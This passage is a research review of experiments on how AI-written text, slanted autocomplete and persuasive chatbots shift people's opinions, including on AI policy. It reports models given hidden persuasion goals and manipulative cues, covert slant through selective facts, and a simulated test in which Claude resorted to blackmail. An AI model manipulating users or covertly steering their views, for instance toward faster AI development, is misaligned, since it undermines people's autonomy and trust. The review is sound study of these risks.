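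Most writers did not notice the slant. Only 10 per cent of those whose own view matched the slant said the assistant's suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it. A small earlier study of film reviews, *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), found much the same. One writer who disliked the film took the run of negative suggestions as a sign that "the system knew [the movie] was bad".

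How participants in the study by Jakesch and colleagues remembered their earlier opinions may be better evidence of unnoticed change than the question about balance. To avoid making participants commit to a position, the researchers waited until the end to ask what they had thought before the task. Random assignment should have made these earlier opinions similar across the groups, but the opinions participants recalled were closer to the assistant's side, by 14 per cent of a standard deviation. Some participants may have changed their minds and then remembered having thought so all along.

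This experiment covered only one topic and had no real measure of participants' opinions beforehand. It also couldn't show whether their opinions shifted because they read the arguments or because they wrote them down. Sterling Williams-Ceci led a larger project to fill these gaps, with Jakesch among her co-authors. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026) reports the project's two preregistered experiments, which had 2,582 participants.

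In the first experiment reported in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could accept them by pressing the tab key. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without suggestions. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about testing mixed in with questions on unrelated topics, which made the study's purpose harder to guess.

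People who wrote with the slanted assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who wrote unaided. They also shifted more than people who had read the list. Dolan reports that the shift also appeared among the writers who saw suggestions but accepted none, around 30 per cent of those who saw any. This result is less secure than the main one because people chose whether to accept suggestions. But those who rejected everything were probably more likely to disagree with the assistant already, which would tend to make any shift look smaller.

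The second experiment covered four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, took the liberal side on some and the conservative side on others. The researchers had asked all 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks before, so they could measure how far each person moved. People given the assistant moved towards its position, while the control group did not.

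The AI's suggestions were plainly slanted. In an example from Science News, someone who typed "In my view" received a suggestion that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Yet about three-quarters of the people who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. The questions they answered may be a poor test of awareness, for reasons a later section explains.

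Williams-Ceci expected that people would resist the suggestions if they knew about the bias, so the researchers warned some participants before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither approach noticeably changed how much their opinions shifted.

Participants in these writing experiments saw no sign that the AI was trying to persuade them, but the researchers had told the models which side to take. Shu, Potter and Röttger studied text from models that nobody had told to take a side, and found smaller effects. An ordinary writing assistant would usually have a weaker slant than the ones in these experiments, though people would use it for much longer than one essay.

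### What happens while people write

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people right after they had written about social media with a slanted assistant, to see how its suggestions influence writers. They replayed each person's session on screen, pausing at particular moments to ask what the person had been thinking. They also analysed records of 1,291 sessions from the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. Those records show how people used the suggestions, but they aren't an independent replication of the change in opinions.

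The interviews suggest that writers respond to suggestions in three steps. First, when a writer stops to think, a suggestion appears within a second or two and takes over their attention. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The writer then decides whether to include the suggestion, usually based on whether they agree with it or at least don't disagree. Finally, they adapt it, for instance by adding an example from their own life.

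People can easily agree with things they would never have thought to say. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news, harassment and mental health because "they weren't wrong!" Another said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the assistant. Participants still felt in control because they could reject or edit any sentence, but Bhat and colleagues point out that they couldn't control which ideas the assistant offered.

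Rejecting a suggestion didn't always stop it from influencing what people wrote about. One participant disliked the assistant's praise of social media and noticed its agenda, but still spent part of the essay arguing against the points it raised.

The session records fit this account. Writers took about 31 per cent of their text from the AI but finished only about 7 per cent sooner. Bhat and colleagues estimate that writers spent at least 37 seconds of a four-minute task considering suggestions. Those with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections, and those with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than the control group.

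The same process could easily occur with a question about AI policy. Someone who is unsure about compulsory safety testing starts an email to their representative, and the assistant suggests a sentence about medical discoveries that testing would delay. They accept the sentence, which may well be true, and add a story about a sick relative. The finished email is about the harm delay would cause, although they had meant to ask what the tests would involve.

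### Why would opinions shift?

Four mechanisms could explain these results, and more than one may be at work.

The simplest way AI text could shift opinions without visibly trying to persuade is through the selection of facts, as in the two invented news summaries about a new model. This could be especially effective if AI text is easy to remember. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found that people recalled more facts from AI summaries of history than from expert blog posts or Wikipedia articles. It is good for a summary to be clear and memorable, but readers will then remember whichever facts the model included.

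Framing can shift opinions even when two texts contain the same facts. One account of a strike might present it as workers defending their livelihoods, and another as a disruption to the city. Shu and colleagues attribute their results to framing, but their experiment did not vary framing separately from the selection of facts, and accounts that differ in emphasis usually also differ in which facts they include. An experiment could separate the two by giving everyone the same facts and varying only their wording and order.

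A third mechanism is attention, as in the interviews by Bhat and colleagues. People can only think about so much at once, and if a suggestion makes them think about addiction, they have less time to think about friendship. Their final opinion then depends more on what they have just been thinking about, even if nothing in the text convinced them. A summary that puts one fact first may affect readers in a similar way, but readers aren't trying to form a thought of their own at that moment, so there is less for the text to interrupt.

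The remaining mechanism is that people persuade themselves by writing. Williams-Ceci suggests three ways this might happen. Suppose someone accepts the sentence about medical discoveries, and a survey then asks whether the government should slow AI development. They might feel uncomfortable contradicting their own email and adjust their answer to match it (cognitive dissonance). If they had no firm opinion, they might infer one from what they wrote (self-perception theory). Or the argument they wrote might come to mind more easily than others (biased scanning).

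Her experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations. One small clue is that opinions also shifted among people who accepted no suggestions, and so never put the AI's words in their essays. Biased scanning can explain their shift quite easily, since they had read and considered the suggestions. Cognitive dissonance and self-perception can explain it only if the suggestions also changed what these people wrote in their own words, which the interviews make plausible.

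Jakesch and colleagues also found that participants' posts leaned toward the assistant's position from the first sentence, and by about the same amount throughout. If good arguments had gradually won people over, the lean should have grown as the posts went on, so the researchers take its steadiness as evidence that new information doesn't explain the whole effect. This evidence is fairly weak, though, because a single good argument at the beginning could produce the same pattern.

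Trust in the source might strengthen all four mechanisms. In the same experiment, 84 per cent of people who agreed with the assistant called it knowledgeable, and only 15 per cent of those who disagreed with it said it wasn't knowledgeable. In the interviews, one participant began to believe the assistant because it wrote like someone who had researched the topic, and then started accepting sentences without reading them to the end. Readers in the study by Röttger and colleagues also had more trust in authors who had used AI, without knowing that AI was involved. Readers seem to take fluent writing as a sign of expertise even when it took the writer no effort.

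### What this means for people who only read

Most people who encounter AI text about AI are reading it, so the group that read a list of arguments is more relevant to the claim about acceleration than the group that used autocomplete. Both groups saw arguments from the same model for the same side, but the readers shifted less, so the half-point figure can't be applied to someone who reads a news summary. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* concludes that part of the effect comes from people building the AI's views into their own writing, which readers don't do.

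The comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effects of reading and writing. The suggestions appeared repeatedly, as people were deciding what to say next, whereas the list appeared only once. People who read the list then wrote an essay on their own, which gave them a chance to think of objections. A summary could shift readers more than the one-sided list did, because it looks like information rather than advocacy and readers might be less skeptical of it. It could also shift them less, because it doesn't argue for anything.

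The experiment on historical accounts gives a more direct estimate for readers. With its five-point scale converted to 0–100, the default GPT-4o accounts shifted readers by about 2.5 points, and the deliberately liberal ones by about 5. On the same scale, the autocomplete shifted writers by about 12. The experiments differed in topic, strength of slant and control groups, so the exact ratios mean little. Still, for someone who reads one default summary, a shift of a few points seems a more reasonable guess than 12.

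Readers also increasingly ask chatbots to draft posts, essays and letters about what they have just read. It isn't clear that this shifts their opinions the way autocomplete does. The British writers usually accepted a finished paragraph unchanged, which involves much less composing than writing with autocomplete, and Röttger and colleagues did not test whether the writers' own opinions had changed afterwards.

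None of these experiments was about AI development. The closest topics were social media, genetically modified organisms and fracking, which also involve disputes about how freely a technology should spread. Shifts on those topics make a shift on AI more plausible, but they don't show how large it would be. If Karell is right that slanted text works best on unfamiliar subjects, a summary of an obscure bill on AI testing might influence readers more than one about whether AI will take their jobs. Readers might also be more suspicious of an AI when it discusses rules for AI than when it discusses a strike in 1919, or they might think it especially well informed about AI.

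The direction of a shift would depend on the slant of the text. Shu and colleagues checked how GPT-4o describes many similar events and found that its default accounts tended to lean liberal, so they had reason to expect a liberal shift. The audits of pro-AI bias looked at career advice, salaries and forecasts rather than summaries of proposals to slow AI down, so they don't show which way those summaries lean. Readers could therefore be just as easily influenced on AI policy and still end up wanting slower AI development.

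## How far do opinions shift when an AI is told to persuade?

Most research on AI persuasion has used models told to persuade. A chatbot's ordinary answers about AI are quite different, but these experiments give a rough upper limit for subtler effects. If a model told to change people's minds shifts their opinions by 10 points on a 100-point scale, a news summary that leaves out an awkward fact should usually shift them by less.

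### Arguing with a chatbot

The 10-point figure that Simon cites comes from a British study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which included three experiments with 76,977 adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to persuade people of a particular position, and people rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, people moved 9.4 points toward the position in the average condition, and those who initially disagreed moved 15.2. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people 15.9 points, and initial opponents 26.5.

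Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Talking to GPT-4o shifted opinions 41 per cent more than reading its message did, and talking to GPT-4.5 shifted them 52 per cent more. These figures imply that the messages alone shifted opinions by about 7 points, which is the more relevant number for people who read about AI but don't discuss it with a chatbot.

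How a company trains its model seems to matter more than the model's size. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in how far they shifted opinions, whereas the researchers predict a gain of 1.6 points from using ten times as much computing power. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added about 0.4 points. A developer could therefore make its chatbot noticeably more persuasive without building a bigger one or knowing much about its users.

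AI persuasion can also shift views about political candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) report four preregistered experiments, three on national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and one on a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Participants exchanged three to five rounds of messages with a model that argued for one side. In the national elections, these conversations shifted preferences more than video adverts typically do. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the experiments show that people can change their views even when they recognise an attempt to persuade them, but are not evidence of unnoticed influence.

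Newer models have also been more persuasive than skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders on ten British policy issues. Participants chatted by text, usually for about 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was human. In the first two studies, AI shifted opinions by 13.9 points compared with a chat about something non-political. Members of the public shifted them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers (in a later study) by 6.9, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The debaters then spent eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place. Their average rose to 9.7, but the increase could be due to chance.

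The debaters had chosen the ten issues because they expected to argue them well, so 13.9 points may be high for a typical issue. But AI also did better than human canvassers when real money was at stake. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group. Talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by 7 pence.

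### What remains months later

Most of the shift fades. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the experiments on voters, about a third remained after more than a month.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest with human experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, and 2,782 answered. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The increase in donations had also disappeared by the time the researchers offered people a new £1 bonus.

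Some of the original 12.9 points may not reflect a real change of mind. After hearing one side of an argument for a quarter of an hour, people may guess what the researchers expect and adjust their answers, which is called a demand effect. The researchers reply that people who were only telling them what they wanted to hear would not still give different answers months later. That is a good reason to think the 1.9 points that remained were a real change, but it gives little reason to think the other 11 were.

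### Facts, accurate or not

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions for an AI model, including storytelling, moral appeals and simply "Be as persuasive as you can". Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

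The contest with human experts was a harder test of this explanation. AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the models write at human length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and AI did no better than the coached debaters. Shorter, slower messages differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that making fewer claims was what reduced AI's persuasiveness. But participants' ratings were consistent with that explanation. The slower AI's ratings fell most for the strength of its arguments and how much people felt they had learned, and less for how enjoyable or understanding it seemed.

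The accuracy of the claims seems to have little effect on how persuasive they are. About 81 per cent of the models' claims in the 2025 study were accurate, but the most persuasive settings tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The falsehoods probably weren't what persuaded people, because explicitly telling a Llama model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. They look more like a by-product of making so many claims.

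Audiences don't seem to penalise the errors, however. In the contest with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had "lied or made things up". Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion.

This suggests that a one-sided choice of true facts about AI, as in the two example news summaries, might persuade people about as well as false claims would.

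### Manipulative wording

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied manipulative techniques by testing Gemini 3 Pro in conversations with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The conversations were about public policy, investments or health supplements.

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative cues, separately from efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour in the direction the model argues for. Their eight cues include appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, vilifying other groups and making people doubt their own perceptions. A model's propensity need not match its efficacy, because people may be unmoved by the cues or persuaded by other means.

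Researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one version they told it to use manipulative cues, and in the other they told it not to deceive people or invent information. The control group read cards with one-sided arguments. In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative cue in the first version, compared with 8.8 per cent in the second. Yet the two versions were about equally effective on policy. Both did better than the cards at changing beliefs and at getting people to say they would sign a petition, but not at getting them to donate.

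The instruction to manipulate did make the model more influential on some measures in the other two domains. In the health conversations, it produced more reversals of opinion, and without it the model was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs that people already held. Among the individual cues, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the model's direction, while vilifying other groups was associated with more. These are correlations, and the model might appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting.

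Looking for manipulative phrases in a chatbot's answers about AI regulation is therefore the wrong way to find out whether the answers change people's minds. The 8.8 per cent figure also doesn't measure how often such phrases appear in default output, because even that version of the model had a side to argue for.

### Labels and warnings

Telling readers that AI wrote a message did not make it less persuasive in an experiment reported in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They chose policies on which few people had strong views. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

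Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to 2.0, so a label might cancel nearly a fifth of the effect, but probably not more. Almost 95 per cent of people who saw the AI or human label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. Calling the model an "expert" may have offset some distrust, and a plainer label might reduce the effect slightly more. Older participants responded less to the message when the label named AI than when it named a human expert.

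A short warning has worked much better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before discussing politics with an AI, some participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Those participants changed their views 48 per cent less than people who got no warning (confidence interval 37 to 60 per cent). In one experiment, also telling some participants which side the AI would take made no significant difference. The warnings did not measurably reduce trust in AI in general.

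The warning reduced the shift by only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the conversations hadn't moved people very far to begin with. Part of this reduction may be a demand effect, since participants who read a warning about manipulation can guess that the researchers hope to see resistance. But the warning may also be more effective than it looks. The AI usually argued against people's initial opinions, and people who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time anyway, which no warning could prevent.

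A label identifies the author, but most people have no particular reason to think an AI cares about student athletes' pay. A warning tells them that the AI may have a motive. Orchinik and Rand based theirs on the psychological theory that people resist persuasion once they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them.

Williams-Ceci's warnings to people writing with slanted autocomplete had no noticeable effect, which is harder to explain. One likely reason is that autocomplete doesn't openly argue with the writer. When a chatbot argues against someone's opinion, a warning about its purpose gives them a reason to argue back. Autocomplete offers to finish the writer's own sentence, and they can know it is biased and still agree with its next suggestion. Once the suggestion is in their essay, they have partly made the case themselves, and a warning about the AI no longer applies to all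 of it.

The writers also had to keep composing their essays, while someone in a chat can spend their whole next message objecting. The warnings may also have had a small effect that experiments of this size could easily miss, such as cutting the 12-point shift among writers by 2 points.

If these explanations are right, warnings about default output may not work well. When a news summary has a mild, unintended slant, there is no persuader whose motives a warning could expose. Its readers are more like the writers than like people in an argument, although they have more time to think than the writers did.

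### Does the laboratory overstate real influence?

Simon accepts that AI can persuade people in experiments but doubts that it will make as much difference elsewhere. Researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot, but outside the laboratory, he argues, getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. People also hear from more than one side, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) raises the possibility that AI-generated messages for opposing sides will cancel out.

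The cost of reaching people removes much of AI's advantage. Simon cites an estimate that, with this cost included, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning. Campaigns would welcome a saving of between a quarter and a half, but it is hardly revolutionary. Hackenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that 14 minutes of sustained discussion would be hard to reproduce without paying people, and that a message's reach may matter more than its persuasiveness.

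Some of the laboratory evidence is less artificial than this suggests. Participants in the 2025 experiments could collect their fee after two exchanges with the chatbot, but they stayed for seven on average. AI also persuaded many people who already disagreed. In the contest with experts, 48 per cent of those who opposed the assigned position supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to different groups of human persuaders. But opponents have more room to move, and people who oppose a policy in a survey may not have cared about it for years.

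The best reply to Simon is that an everyday chatbot, unlike a political campaign, doesn't have to win people's attention. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a bill on AI testing has already decided to read the answer, and may have no opinion about the bill yet. Messages can also cancel out only if they come from both sides. If most chatbots had the same slant on AI policy, as the 11 models that overestimated AI salaries did on pay, asking a second chatbot wouldn't supply the missing side, though newspapers and friends still might.

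This reply works only for small effects. A person who reads a three-sentence answer isn't spending 14 minutes with 37 factual claims, so anyone who makes this reply can't also expect such an answer to produce the 13.9-point shift.

### How firm is the ceiling?

In these experiments, a persuasive message shifted people by about 7 points and a conversation by around 9 to 14. The 2.5-point effect of GPT-4o's default historical accounts is well below both. A claim that one ordinary summary moves readers 20 points towards wanting faster AI development would need very strong evidence.

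The ceiling doesn't show how far below it the true effect lies, or in which direction the effect goes. The figure for individual claims gives a rough idea of scale. If each extra claim in a written summary were also worth 0.3 points, a summary with four more facts on one side than the other would move a reader by about 1.2 points. But that figure comes from conversations in which the model argued for one side throughout, so it may not apply to written summaries.

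The ceiling may also be too low for a summary that readers don't suspect of trying to persuade them. If a warning about motives can halve the effect of a conversation, some people presumably resist obvious persuasion even without one. Their resistance would have lowered the measured ceiling.

AI may also be able to shift opinions further towards some positions than others. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 British adults said whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. The researchers assigned some versions of the model one of these positions, without telling them to persuade anyone, and assigned another version no position. People moved towards the model's assigned position, but further when it was pro-feminist. They also moved in the pro-feminist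 direction after talking to the version with no assigned position.

This finding comes from one topic and one model, but it suggests that a model may be most persuasive when its instructions match its existing slant. Averaging across many issues and both sides would hide the effect. If models have a pro-AI slant on policy, they might argue more effectively for acceleration than for a pause, even with equivalent instructions. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to hear the same model argue for acceleration or for a pause.

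## Does reading about AI change attitudes toward AI?

Most of the experiments described so far measured opinions on subjects such as strikes, elections and the death penalty. Other researchers have given people texts about AI and then asked what they think of AI. Their results show fairly clearly that reading can change attitudes toward AI, at least when the text openly takes a side. But humans wrote most of these texts, so the results don't show that a chatbot's default output has the same effect.

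### Articles for and against AI

In May 2024, American researchers randomly assigned about 3,000 people to three groups. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, such as more accurate diagnoses and personalised teaching. Another read an article of similar length on the risks of AI in the same areas, such as students no longer learning to write. All three groups read a one-sentence definition of AI, and the control group read nothing else. Everyone then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows the difference between each article's readers and the control group, converted to a 100-point scale.

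| Question | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI have good effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +6.7 | −13.3 |
| Do you support the further development of AI? | +4.0 | −11.2 |
| Is it important for the federal government to regulate AI? | no clear change | +3.5 |
| Should scientists understand all the problems AI might cause before releasing more of it? | no clear change | +5.2 |

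The second row matters most for the claim about acceleration, but the researchers report exactly the same two figures for a separate question about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. That could be a coincidence or a copying mistake. They also excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so this rule couldn't apply to them, and the people left in the other two groups may have been more patient or more interested in AI than the control group.

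People can support further AI development without wanting it to go faster. The last question in the table is the closest to one about pace, and only the risks article changed people's answers to it. Readers of the benefits article became more positive about AI, but there is no sign that they wanted companies to release it with less caution.

The risks article also shifted support for development almost three times as far as the benefits article did. People may react more strongly to bad news, or they may already have heard most of the good news. Either way, the result suggests that a model could influence readers more by leaving out dangers, such as a failed safety test, than by praising AI.

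Shorter messages have had smaller effects. In an older experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, support for AI was 59 per cent among people who read a sentence about AI as social progress, 55 per cent among people who read a sentence about AI as a Pandora's box, and 58 per cent among people who read neither. Adding pictures of friendly assistants or menacing film robots made no difference.

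Praise for AI can also reduce support for regulation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans. Positive messages about AI's effect on the environment made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of government subsidies for adopting AI. It isn't clear why these messages reduced support for regulation when the benefits article didn't. Perhaps a message changes people's minds about rules more easily when it deals with one specific problem that the rules might address.

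### Headlines that ChatGPT rewrote

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the closest thing to a test of AI-written text about AI. Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep differences in style from affecting the results. Participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or none.

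The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The difference was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6 to 7 points out of 100. The third experiment also measured this on a ten-point scale, where the difference was only about 3 points out of 100 and was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

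Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as bias and misinformation. They found no consistent evidence that it does. The existential headlines seemed to make present harms look less serious in the second experiment, but that result did not replicate in the third. People considered present harms more likely than extinction whichever headlines they saw. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that harms close to people's own lives raise more concern, based partly on a test of messages on 1,063 people. They aim to mobilise the public, so they have more of a stake in the answer than Hoes and Gilardi do.

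ChatGPT rewrote the headlines in these experiments, but the researchers chose the headlines and decided which side each group would see. The results show that text worded by a chatbot can change beliefs about AI, but they don't show which facts a chatbot would select if nobody had asked it to take a side. The reported effects are also on beliefs about what AI might do, not on how fast people want it to develop.

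### The same facts in different words

Hou and colleagues tested whether a much subtler influence, human-like language about AI, changes how readers see the technology. They recruited 900 Americans with no training in computer science and analysed the answers of the 815 who got at least seven of nine reading questions right. Each person read seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles. Some read about language models, in articles from the internet company Cloudflare, *MIT Technology Review* and OpenAI. Others read about recommendation systems, software that suggests films or products, in two articles from the chipmaker NVIDIA and one from a computing magazine.

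The researchers then edited each set of articles into two versions with the same facts. The versions differed in whether the verbs suggested human activity and whether the AI acted by itself or people used it as a tool. For example, "AI is crafting content" has a human-like verb and presents the AI as acting by itself, unlike "AI is being used to produce content". In the human-like version of one article, nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do". The plainer version has "the mechanisms behind them" instead.

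Between 162 and 191 people read each of these four packets. Another 97 read an unedited packet about the dangers of AI, with excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and an Anthropic report describing a simulated test in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail.

Before and after reading, everyone answered questions on five subjects:

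- who is responsible when someone uses AI and it leads to harm
- whether humans might lose control of AI
- whether AI will match or replace human workers, such as doctors and teachers
- how far testing can prevent harm from AI
- whether AI is good or bad for society

If the two versions of an article have similar effects, an ordinary significance test can't show whether the wording really makes no difference or the study was too small to detect one. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

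Bayes factor for no effect = probability of the data if wording makes no difference ÷ probability of the data if it does

A Bayes factor of 1 favours neither hypothesis. Hou and colleagues treat anything between one third and 3 as inconclusive, above 3 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong evidence. For the question about AI's effect on society, the factor was 8.2 in favour of the wording making no difference. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 89 per cent confident of that.

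With both subjects combined, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect, with factors from 3.8 to 9.2. The remaining measure, whether AI will be as good as human teachers, was inconclusive. For the articles about language models alone, seven measures favoured no effect and six were inconclusive.

### How small an effect could the experiment rule out?

The 89 per cent figure depends on what "makes a difference" means. To calculate a Bayes factor, researchers have to specify how large the effect would probably be if there were one. Hou and colleagues used a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one eighth of the scale, or 12.5 points out of 100. That is a large effect for this research. GPT-4o's default accounts of history shifted readers by about 2.5 points, and under the bell curve, an effect smaller than that has only about a 16 per cent chance.

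The choice matters because a hypothesis that predicts large effects fits the data poorly when the observed effect is tiny. Hou and colleagues checked this by halving the width of the curve. Among readers of the articles on language models, the evidence for no effect on the question about society fell from 6.6 to 3.4. It still favoured no effect, but only just passed their threshold.

By a rough calculation from the published figures, the human-like wording made people's view of AI's effect on society less than 1 point more positive on a 100-point scale, with a margin of error of 2 or 3 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a 10-point effect, but little evidence for or against a 2-point one. A later section discusses how to set such limits in advance.

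Human-like wording, such as a sentence about how a model thinks, might also impress some readers and frighten others, and their changes in attitude would then cancel out in the average. This kind of wording isn't inherently for or against AI, so a study of wording that does take a side, such as calling a safety test an "inspection" or a "delay", could have a different result.

### What the danger packet changed

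The packet on dangers had a much clearer effect. Its readers' rating of AI's impact on society fell by 0.40 on a five-point scale, or 10 points out of 100, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 8 points. The Bayes factor in favour of a change was about 147,000 for the first measure and 37 for the second. Readers of the other four packets became slightly more positive about AI's impact, so the gap between the groups was about 12.5 points. That is close to the 11-point effect of the risks article on support for AI development.

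People who had just read about the danger of humans losing control of AI ended up more worried about it than the other groups, even though their agreement that it might happen seemed to fall slightly. Agreement fell by 3.5 points among these readers, compared with 7 to 19 points in the other groups. It probably fell in every group because Hou and colleagues, to avoid repetition, asked about different statements before and after the reading, and the later ones were more extreme (for example, that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off).

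Hou and colleagues also asked people to describe a picture of a conversation with a chatbot, and counted the human-like phrases in the descriptions. Readers of the danger packet used more of these phrases afterwards. The researchers call this strong evidence, but their Bayes factor is 2.7, which is inconclusive by their own standard.

### The articles that were meant to be neutral

Hou and colleagues chose the articles in the other four packets because they seemed neither for nor against AI. Yet all four groups came away with a slightly more positive view of AI's effect on society, by about 2.5 points out of 100 on average. This finding may be more relevant to the claim about acceleration than the one the researchers were looking for. The change was statistically significant in three of the four groups, though none of these results would remain significant after a strict correction for the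 13 measures.

Readers can therefore become slightly more favourable toward AI after reading explanatory articles, even when the articles don't argue for it. Companies with a commercial interest in AI wrote several of these articles, which may help explain the shift. An article about what a product can do is likely to make the product look useful, even if its tone is neutral. Chatbots write many explanations of this kind.

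Nobody in the experiment read about something unrelated to AI, so answering the same question twice, or spending half an hour thinking about AI in a paid study, might have produced the same change. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, partly addresses this problem by comparing passages warning about technology with a *WIRED* article about AI that doesn't mention AGI or existential risk. But an experiment on whether neutral explanations shift readers would also need a group that reads about an unrelated topic, such as gardening.

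### Does worry become a wish to slow down?

Few experiments have directly measured people's views on the pace of AI development. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a summary of a master's dissertation at Oxford, describes one in which 1,200 Americans read articles about AI risk with different emotional appeals, then said whether they supported a six-month pause on some AI development. The most frightening article increased support the most. People who felt more fear were more likely to support a pause, and people who felt more hope were less likely to.

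The claim about acceleration depends on the result about hope, because an upbeat text about AI presumably makes some readers hopeful. That result is weaker than the one about the articles themselves. The experiment randomized which articles people read but not how they felt, so people who are hopeful about AI may have opposed a pause anyway.

Fear also mattered less to support for regulation than to support for a pause. To increase support for regulation, convincing people that it would work seemed even more important than frightening them. A text could therefore change readers' views on the speed of AI development without changing their views on regulation, or vice versa.

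The evidence on news reports is less conclusive. *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI* asked people, before and after they saw a news item, whether the government should enforce a pause. Support afterwards was highest in the survey that used a CNBC item, at 52 per cent, followed by the one that used a CNN item, at 44 per cent. Each item had its own survey, so the gap could reflect who answered rather than what they saw.

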